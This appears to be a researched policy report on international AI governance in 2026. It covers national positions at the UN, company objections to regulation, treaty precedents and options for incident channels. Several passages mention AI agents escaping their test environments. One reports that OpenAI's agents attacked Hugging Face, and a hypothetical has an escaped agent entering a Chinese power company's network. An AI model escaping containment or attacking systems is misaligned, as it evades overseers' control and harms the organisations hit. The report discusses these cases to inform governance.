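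The published text of the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), adds that a focus on safety "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world left unused for decades. High costs, accidents and national decisions probably did far more to hold back nuclear power than IAEA inspections. He also complained that the Global Dialogue had an "atmosphere of fear", though its first session was still five months away.

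Kratsios offered developing countries American technology instead. The US government would help them finance imports of American AI and integrate their own companies' products with it. It would also send technical volunteers through a new branch of the Peace Corps. The offer would suit governments that mainly want access, but Washington would set the terms and could change them.

Some developing countries have asked for more than that. At the 2025 Council meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister said a global framework was necessary because a few countries and companies held immense power. Pakistan's defence minister wanted AI governance to rest on the UN's legitimacy.

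The American government also worries about who would write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or had come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. It preferred cooperation among "likeminded nations". Such a club would keep China out of the negotiations but leave China free to offer other countries a different forum, as it has done with WAICO.

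### Where the United States will cooperate

In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he said officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). He called these "real-world harms" and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

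The administration does not oppose all rules or tests at home either. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the public would trust AI only if policies protected its interests, and he favoured rules for particular sectors and uses. In the week of Helberg's remarks, according to Nextgov, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the federal government review new models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release, though companies can refuse. The government thus accepts that someone outside the developer may need to examine a model early, and mainly disputes who should do it.

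The United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the February summit, along with China, the European Union and all the other G7 countries, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. Such declarations create no authority, so signing one was consistent with what Kratsios said.

This is one administration's position, and it is fairly recent. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which all 193 members accepted in March 2024. That December, it made AI a main subject of its Security Council presidency. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted how different Kratsios's tone was less than a year later. A future president could change course again, though the country's lead in AI will give any president a reason to protect its freedom of action.

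Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. He sounded a little more flexible in early November. Reuters reported that he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

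Negotiators could try to meet Trump's condition about China by proposing limits that bind both countries, with checks that each could trust. Such limits would not put the United States behind, but they would require the kind of international verification that his officials have been reluctant to discuss.

### Argentina, Nigeria and India

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to much more than Trump does. At the General Assembly in September 2026, he said that government control of AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", Jahangir and Hendrix report. He promised not to regulate AI before problems appeared, to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents, and offer them tax breaks. Three months earlier, he had promised technology companies a special legal framework that would keep AI "unregulated", according to the Buenos Aires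 Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026).

Milei also opposes the UN as a place to make rules. In his 2025 speech he condemned a "supranational model of governance" run by international bureaucrats and wanted the UN to spend its resources only on peace and security (Cohen, 2025, *Argentina's Milei criticises UN in fiery General Assembly address*). In 2026 he called the UN useless (Idiart, 2026, *Javier Milei, ante la ONU*). His government would not accept an all-states body with any power over AI, however the body's members voted.

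Waiting to regulate can be reasonable, because officials who act early may ban something useful or guard against the wrong danger. Countries that wait usually rely on lawsuits, which give companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the damage they cause. Milei's plan would also limit liability, which would weaken that incentive. Waiting also works badly when the damage is irreversible or falls on people abroad, who may have no practical way to sue in Argentina.

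Argentina is also offering itself as the kind of refuge that advocates of universal rules worry about, at least for companies that run AI agents but don't train frontier models.

Nigeria's complaint is about priorities. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, schools, farming and government. His remarks don't rule out an all-states body. Nigeria could support one that shared computing power and training while opposing one that mainly set limits.

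Limits on frontier training would not stop a Nigerian hospital from using today's models, as supporters of limits usually reply, but they could delay better and cheaper models that the hospital might want later. Countries with few doctors have more to lose from such a delay, but they also have fewer resources to deal with an attack that uses AI. Nigeria would find it easier to accept a body that weighed both risks than one whose only job was preventing harm.

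India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", with its own models and policies. India also takes part in international cooperation on AI. It hosted the February summit, proposed the Delhi Declaration and in September joined the EU, Brazil, Kenya and others in signing a declaration on multilateral cooperation and UN reform. Given Jaishankar's position, India would probably resist a body that could license Indian models or dictate where they may be used.

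A treaty could address most of this concern by covering only models above a high capability threshold and leaving the rest to national law. The conflict would return if an Indian developer reached the threshold. India would probably refuse to join an AI treaty that let today's leaders continue while stopping newcomers, as it refused to join the NPT.

### Russia and China want the UN, on their own terms

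In 2025, Russia's representative told the UN Security Council that AI as a general subject did not fit its mandate, and that the Council, with only 15 members, too many of them Western, might impose the interests of the leading countries. He said Russia did not oppose the UN as a whole and wanted it to coordinate work on AI. He also criticised the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris for leaving out most developing countries.

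That last criticism resembles the UN advisory body's own, but Russia's alternative has problems too. Xinhua reported that at the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia could then block any common rule, and the companies that know most about frontier models would have no formal role. Russia does not always insist on consensus itself, since its own draft resolution on AI passed a UN committee in November on a divided vote.

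China has consistently supported the UN's role in governing AI, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, calls the UN the main channel for that work. On 23 September Fu said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and called for developing countries to have more say. He wanted governments to work towards a global framework with broad consensus, and invited more of them to join WAICO.

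Fu objected to small exclusive groups and to pressure on countries to choose sides. In another Council debate on 24 November, he called on states to protect every country's right to peaceful technology and to avoid "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He probably meant American export controls on advanced chips, but the same objection would apply to Belfield's plan to let only certified countries import such chips. China wants a body with a seat for everyone, but it would probably oppose one of the strongest tools scholars have proposed for such a body.

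### What each speaker asked for on 23 September 2026

Speakers at the Council's September meeting voiced most of these positions. France had invited Yoshua Bengio and company leaders Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The table gives the main requests of five speakers.

| Speaker | Asked for | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Allies and partners to share in AI's benefits | A pause in development; new global governance structures |
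| Fu Cong, China | The UN as main channel; free choice of technology; open-source AI; cooperation in emergencies | Exclusive groups; pressure to take sides |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for warnings | Standards that protect established companies; any one company or country imposing its views through AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; verification; common safety tests; notice of serious incidents | Leaving safety to individual companies |
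| Yoshua Bengio, UN Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents; shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Leaving countries to face the risks alone |

The requests were most similar on incident reporting. Altman, Amodei and Bengio all wanted a shared system for it, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio also asked for a common definition of an incident, which matters because without one, governments could not compare companies' records or see a pattern. If an agent leaves its test environment and damages nothing, one company might report an incident while another records a successful test.

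Fu also wanted countries to improve their joint response to emergencies, Xinhua reported. Helberg had mentioned cyberattacks as a subject on which the United States might coordinate, and Washington and Beijing had already made their narrow deal on AI incidents. A reporting system therefore seems to have the best chance of any request made that day, if countries can join it without joining a new organisation.

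Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons should also be hard to oppose, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop them. His ban would add duties for AI developers, such as testing whether a model helps people make such weapons. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump promised to lead a related effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. That system would help inspectors check laboratories, whereas Amodei also wants to check the AI itself.

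The speakers disagreed more about standards. Altman wanted countries to use common tests so they could compare evidence and verify whether others were complying (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards and planned to pursue it through the G20, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

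Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". His objection left some room for common tests, since companies and national institutes can agree on a test without creating a new organisation. In New Delhi he had announced an American initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents. If Altman's standards were developed that way, other countries could use them but would have no vote on them.

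Kratsios and Fu both told other countries to keep control of their own AI, and both were competing to supply the technology. Kratsios promised American systems that partners could own and adapt, while Fu promoted open-source models, which are China's speciality. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described the two countries as divided over whether AI needed global guardrails or should be left largely to the market.

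In the remarks that news agencies reported, neither the company leaders nor Bengio asked for a new organisation in which every state would vote. Their requests need cooperation from many countries, especially the United States, which has legal power over OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the UK and France nor a majority of the General Assembly could replace US cooperation.

The company leaders also promised restraint. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, and Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since their calls to "pace the frontier". A company can release a safe model while holding back a dangerous one, so the releases don't prove that either leader was insincere. But outsiders had no way to check whether the companies were holding anything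 back, which is the best argument for the verification that both men requested.

### What companies object to

Companies have stated their objections most clearly in disputes over national and European rules. The same arguments would apply to a world body that adopted similar rules.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, opposes building in controls that would let a government disable the chips remotely. In an August 2025 company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such controls would be "a gift to hackers" and destroy trust in American technology. At the time, some American lawmakers wanted chips that could report their location, and Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip it sold in China.

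The security argument is sound against a remote switch, because criminals could exploit one. It is weaker against a device that only records how a chip has been used, which is closer to what the UN Scientific Advisory Board described, though such a device could still have flaws. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in objecting, since foreign buyers may avoid chips that Washington can monitor. An all-states body might help with this problem, because a government would probably accept a monitoring device more readily if an agency in which it had a vote had tested and approved it.

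In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties, went far beyond the EU's AI Act, and would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, so several other large American companies did not agree that it was unworkable. But Meta had built much of its AI work on models that anyone could download. A developer cannot recall such a model after release, which makes duties to control its later use much harder to meet.

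In June 2025, the trade group CCIA Europe, whose members include Meta, Google and Apple, asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act because companies would soon have to comply while important guidance was still missing. A world body could create the same problem if governments agreed on duties before working out the technical details. Its founders could avoid this by having each duty take effect only after the guidance was published, but a slow committee could then delay the duty indefinitely.

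Companies also have secrets to protect. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report on its research because competitors might use it. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Delangue suggested to the Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Defenders could learn a great deal from those records, but so could rivals and attackers. A confidential incident office could receive the full trace and publish only what others need to protect themselves.

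The United States is among those who have worried that politicians will overrule engineers, and its delegate in Geneva wanted industry to help shape standards. Companies often understand the technology better than governments, but they also have a financial interest in what the standards require.

### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In May of that year, Altman had suggested to the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar accusation in Paris in June 2025, claiming Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied having said so. Kratsios made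 a similar criticism in New Delhi, warning that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents".

If every developer had to pay 5 million dollars for an audit, that would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a 5-billion-dollar model and 10 per cent to the cost of a 50-million-dollar one. A rule that applies equally to everyone can therefore still help the largest companies. They also employ more lawyers and are more likely to know the officials who write the tests.

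According to Stanciuc, Altman addressed this worry at the Council by saying that standards should not lock in established companies and should work for developers of both open and closed models. Such a statement is easy to make, but some designs would put it into practice. For example, the binding rules that OpenAI has supported for the few most advanced laboratories would apply mainly to OpenAI and its largest rivals, and would not burden small developers.

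Such an exemption may be hard to maintain, because each time governments lowered the compute threshold to account for more efficient training, the rules would cover smaller companies. Public funding for their audits would help, and so would a threshold based on what a model can do, if governments could agree on how to measure it.

The accusers also have interests, since Nvidia sells more chips when nobody limits training, and Meta had good commercial reasons to oppose rules that burdened downloadable models. A company's motive is a reason to examine its proposal closely, but not enough to reject it. It is more useful to ask who would pay for compliance, who would be exempt and who would write the tests.

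Most members of an all-states body would have no frontier developer of their own to protect, so they should be less inclined to favour the incumbents. But governments without experts might depend on those companies for advice. Those governments would be in a stronger position if the body published companies' submissions and paid for independent advisers, including some from smaller developers and from countries that mainly buy AI.

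## Would an all-states body be too slow or too short of expertise?

Critics of an all-states body expect it to move too slowly for AI and to have too few people who understand the technology. Earlier treaties and agencies offer the best evidence on both points.

### How long four negotiations took

The table counts from when governments agreed to hold talks, which is often years after someone first suggested a treaty.

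| Negotiation | Talks agreed | Text adopted | Entry into force | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 11, from countries with two-thirds of world consumption |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 65 |
| UN cybercrime convention | December 2019 | December 2024 | Not yet; three ratifications by December 2026 | 40 |
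| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | No treaty | – | – |

The Montreal Protocol took less than four years from start to finish, about as long as the IAEA's statute, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 17.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the subject closest to AI governance. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on them. The convention decides by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The parties instead gave an expert group two years to draft a text, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

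The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. If all 128 parties to the convention had voted under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough to start negotiations. The 98 may include some states outside the convention, but the proposal would have had a good chance of passing. The resulting treaty might still not have covered the United States and Russia, two of the most important military powers, because they could have refused to join.

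### Why some went faster

The Montreal Protocol required fairly little at first. Its parties agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, and then to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years. The parties also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

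The ratification rule helped too. It required the largest users to join but did not make them wait for dozens of small countries. An AI treaty could copy this by taking effect once countries with two-thirds of the world's frontier computing power had ratified it. But the United States has an estimated three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it would be able to stop the treaty from taking effect.

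The chemical weapons talks were slow mainly because of Cold War politics. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory until 1987. The United States wanted to keep a small part of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined, and dropped that demand only in May 1991. Negotiators then finished the text within 16 months, and ratification took more than four years after that.

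The cybercrime negotiators had a deadline and could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. In August 2024 Iran tried to remove a human rights clause and lost the vote 102 to 23. The talks also narrowed the treaty. Russia, which had proposed it, wanted it to cover "extremism" and "subversion", but the final text covers hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. People who feared that governments would use the treaty against their critics had reason to welcome the narrower version.

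States have agreed on the treaty's text, but it is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories but only three ratifications two years after adoption. The United States has not signed. In January 2026, states also failed to reach consensus on the rules for how organisations outside government could take part in meetings of the treaty's parties (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

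These four cases cannot prove a general rule. They differed in the difficulty of their subjects as well as in their voting rules, and a different choice of treaties could make the UN look much faster or slower.

### Do more members slow things down?

Research on larger samples suggests that size matters more in negotiating an agreement than in running an organisation. Rose and Moser (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements made between 1988 and 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. The sample leaves out talks that never produced an agreement, and few regional trade agreements have anywhere near 193 participants.

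In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) found that membership size had no significant effect on how many decisions existing organisations made. They counted decisions by the main governing bodies of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and compared each year's output with the same organisation's earlier output, controlling for factors including staff numbers, the range of subjects and how much members disagreed.

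Voting rules mattered more. The researchers scored organisations on how far they used majority voting instead of national vetoes. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that score was associated with a 0.14 rise in an index of long-term output, where 1 means roughly no change from the past. Majority voting had no clear effect on its own in the short term.

These results show what tends to happen when an organisation gains members, but they don't directly compare a club of seven with a body of 193. For the UN, the researchers counted the decisions of the 15-member Security Council. They measured output by the number of decisions, so ten minor resolutions would count for more than one major treaty.

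The European Union grew from 15 to 25 members in a single day in 2004. *Too big to run?* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2011) argues that enlargement makes decisions harder to organise. Yet the EU produced more legislation in the next decade than in the previous one, and decided some important types of law faster. The EU has a large permanent staff and often decides by majority, so an AI body without either might cope less well with growth.

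Sommerer and colleagues also examined access for companies, experts and campaign groups. Moving from low to high access was associated with a rise of 0.24 in the long-term index in the organisations with the most majority voting, but a fall of 0.17 in those with the least. An AI body that wanted technical advice from developers would therefore have another reason to avoid deciding by consensus, since a single government could block any proposal based on that advice.

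Majority voting would not be unusual. Sommerer and colleagues cite a survey of 266 international organisations in 2004, in which 44 per cent used majority voting, 18 per cent used weighted voting, and 35 per cent relied on unanimity or consensus.

A larger membership could also weaken an agreement, because under consensus the least willing state can limit what everyone else does. In 2013 Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested for this trade-off in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with very specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter them. More countries joined treaties that offered assistance. This is encouraging for an AI body that combined inspections with access to computing power, although states may have accepted monitoring mainly in treaties that required little of them.

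### How far AI moved while the UN organised a meeting

Governments promised the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, and it first met on 6 July 2026, about 21 months later. AI changed a great deal in that time. METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's research, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks are mostly in software.

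*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have doubled about six times in the 21.5 months between the Compact and the Dialogue, a roughly 60-fold increase.

Progress was slower for part of the period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several estimates, depending on which models it includes. The table applies each rate to the 652 days between the Compact and the Dialogue. Its third row uses ryan_greenblatt's rates for 2024 and 2025, and the November estimate for 2026.

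| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 5.0 | 30-fold |
| Slower rates for 2024 and 2025 | 185, 135, then 110 days | 5.0 | 30-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 6.0 | 60-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 7.3 | 160-fold |

Small errors in the rate also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in each case. A 10 per cent change in either direction would turn 60-fold into about 40-fold or 100-fold.

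A given multiple also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

These figures measure the technology, not the harm caused by delay. A model with 60 times the horizon isn't necessarily 60 times as dangerous. The Dialogue cannot make rules, so holding it a year earlier would probably have prevented little harm. Delay would matter more for a body that could require tests or order a developer to report an incident.

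### Rules that can change without a new treaty

A treaty on AI would need frequent updates, especially if it set a limit on compute. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten existing controls through a procedure called adjustment:

1. A party proposes a change, and all parties receive it at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. The change needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
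4. Six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol first used adjustment in London in June 1990, when they replaced the plan to halve CFC use with a plan to end it by 2000. The change took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting they added new chemicals to the protocol, which required an amendment that countries had to ratify. The amendment took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustment. In November 1992 the parties used adjustment again to bring the end date for CFCs forward to 1996.

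The voting rule is a working example of the separate majorities that could ease Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping.

But even adjustment may be too slow for some AI rules. A change that took as long as the London one would need about 14 months, including six months' notice and eight months to take effect. If training efficiency tripled every year, developers would by then need only about a quarter as much compute for the same capability. Negotiators could agree in advance on a formula that lowered the compute limit every few months, with a vote needed only to change the formula.

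The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another way to keep rules from going out of date. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on its lists. The lists mainly determine what countries must declare and inspectors can check. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, that family of chemicals was not listed. Members did not agree to add it until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, but using these chemicals as weapons had been illegal all along. An AI treaty could likewise ban certain harmful uses in general terms and use technical thresholds only to decide which models to test.

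### Could it hire people who understand AI?

An international AI inspectorate would have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more than governments do. Governments and international agencies also differ in what their experts are allowed to see.

| | UN Scientific Panel | Chemical weapons inspectorate | UK AI Security Institute | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 experts with other jobs, supported by UN staff | About 500 | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Often thousands |
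| Typical pay for an experienced specialist | No comparable staff salary | UN-style scale; about $150,000–200,000 after tax at New York rates | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements | Often $300,000–500,000 in 2025 advertisements, plus shares |
| Recruitment | Open applications; General Assembly appoints | Competitive, with attention to regional balance; usually seven years at most | Competitive, including former company researchers | Competitive |
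| Access to what it studies | Published research; no right to test models | Legal right to inspect declared sites | Unreleased models, by agreement with developers | Its own models at every stage |

The UN ties its professional salaries to those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one. These salaries can attract good lawyers, economists and chemists, but they don't match what AI researchers can earn elsewhere. Member states could allow an exception. Paying 200 specialists 500,000 dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year, about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget but little compared with what companies spend on training models. Governments might find it harder to justify the higher pay to their other international staff than to fund it.

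The British institute's hiring suggests that public bodies can recruit good people without matching company pay. It has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who could work on public safety and still test the newest models. Most countries could not do the same, because they have neither the money nor the influence to get developers to share their models. An all-states body could give them a share in a common team.

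Lack of access would probably limit such a team more than low pay would. A group less distinguished than the UN Scientific Panel might discover more than the Panel does if it had a legal right to examine unreleased models. That right would also make it easier to recruit researchers, because they would have interesting work to do.

Regional balance is a smaller obstacle to expertise than critics sometimes suggest. The UN panel had far more applicants than places, so selectors could consider nationality and still be demanding about expertise. A larger body would have more trouble finding enough specialists in fields where few people anywhere have experience, such as checking how developers trained a model.

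Governments may also interfere with the experts they hire. Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, used the first quantitative data set on the performance of international organisations. He argues that the main obstacle to good performance is states using organisations for narrow national ends, rather than officials pursuing their own agendas. According to Sommerer and colleagues, Lall found that organisations performed better only when their staff were independent in practice, not just on paper.

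### How chemical inspectors built their skills

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has 193 member states. Each state has a vote at the yearly conference, and a 41-member council supervises the staff. The OPCW is therefore a test of whether governments can share control of a technical agency without ruining its work.

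After 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a preparatory commission spent four years writing procedures, buying equipment, and recruiting and training inspectors for the future Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. As a result, inspections could begin within weeks of the convention taking effect in April 1997. An AI agency could use a long ratification period in the same way, although the tests its staff learned at the start might be obsolete by the end.

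The OPCW also relies on outside laboratories. It sends them test samples and grades their analysis, and a laboratory that performs badly loses its approved status until it improves. When inspectors collect a sample that needs outside analysis, they send portions of it, along with control samples, to at least two approved laboratories. A government that disputes the result then has to explain why separate laboratories reached it. An AI agency could test evaluators similarly, by giving them models with hidden dangerous abilities and checking whether the evaluators find those abilities.

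Inspected states receive the names of inspectors in advance and can refuse particular people. Under a similar rule, the United States could exclude a Chinese inspector from its AI companies without blocking an inspection. If it refused too many people, though, the agency might not have enough specialists left to do the work.

Most professional staff at the IAEA can serve for only seven years. Members wanted to avoid a permanent bureaucracy and give more nationalities a turn, but the agency has also lost experienced inspectors because of the rule. A limit might do less harm at an AI body, because knowledge of AI goes out of date faster. Such a body could use shorter postings to recruit people straight from companies, provided they sold their shares and did not inspect a recent employer.

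By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is strong evidence that a body that includes nearly every state can do difficult technical work. But the members agreed on what to destroy and how to measure it, and the chemistry was decades old, whereas an AI inspectorate would still have to invent many of its tests.

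Political control has also caused damage. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, and members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful because it threatened the organisation's independence. The agency's inspectors still went on to blame Syria's government for several chemical attacks, despite strong opposition from Russia. But the tribunal's ruling came too late to prevent the dismissal, and the head of an AI agency would need stronger protection if a government with frontier developers wanted to suppress a finding.

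### Slow to found, quick to act?

Governments took about 17 years to create the OPCW, but it acted quickly in Syria. On 21 August 2013, a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The OPCW's council approved the plan on 27 September, and inspectors reached Damascus four days later. By the end of October, Syria had destroyed its declared equipment for making the weapons. Inspectors later found that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

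The agency could move within days because it already had trained staff, equipment and legal authority. It also had the support of the United States and Russia. The IAEA also had trained staff when it dealt with Iran, but governments chose to give diplomacy more time.

The OPCW's founders also tried to prevent delay in urgent cases. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The inspection needs no vote of approval and goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because openly accusing another government is politically risky.

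Negotiators could adopt the same default for serious AI incidents. Once a model crossed an agreed threshold or an agent escaped from testing, a review would start automatically unless a large majority objected. Governments would not have to assemble a majority in a crisis, and none would have to make the first accusation.

Delay in founding a body happens once, and governments can reduce it by starting with a General Assembly resolution, as they did for the UN Scientific Panel. A consensus rule can delay every later decision, and it is hard to remove because any member that benefits from its veto can block the change. Governments that accept consensus to found an AI body sooner could lose far more time afterwards.

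## Could a smaller group, a network or a mixed design do better?

Governments have other options if they want to avoid the delays of a body with 193 voters. Two powerful countries can warn each other about accidents, a coalition can sign a declaration, and national institutes can test models and share what they learn. An international body could certify national regulators. States could also combine an assembly of all countries with a small board and a team of expert inspectors.

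| Design | Speed | Technical skill | Coverage of frontier AI | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country incident channel | Weeks to agree | Depends on who staffs it | Most large developers, but only for incidents | Low outside the two countries |
| Coalition declaration | Weeks | High, if developers take part | Companies and countries that sign | Moderate; most countries had no part in drafting |
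| Network of institutes | Already running | High in a few countries | Models that developers agree to share | Moderate |
| Certification of regulators | Probably years | National regulators do most of the work | Any country that needs the trade | Depends on who writes the standards |
| Mixed body | Years to found, then possibly days to act | High, if it can hire and protect experts | Depends on the United States and China joining | Highest |

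### The US–China deal on AI incidents

The United States and China announced their deal on 25 and 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Each official version, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is three sentences long. The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", scheduled the next exchange for November and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's version used "AI".

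Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements also did not specify who would staff the US-China incident channel or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

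Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from testing and entered the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might assume that the US government had sent it. A call from Washington within the hour could prevent retaliation, but only if a US official had the authority to make it and Chinese officials believed the caller. An arrangement for such calls would be worth having even if the two countries agreed on nothing else.

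The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two countries would also use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not mentioned testing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He did not say whether the incident channel was working in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

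Neither government presents the deal as a substitute for wider governance. Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance, according to Stan, and Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry still wanted the UN to be the main channel.

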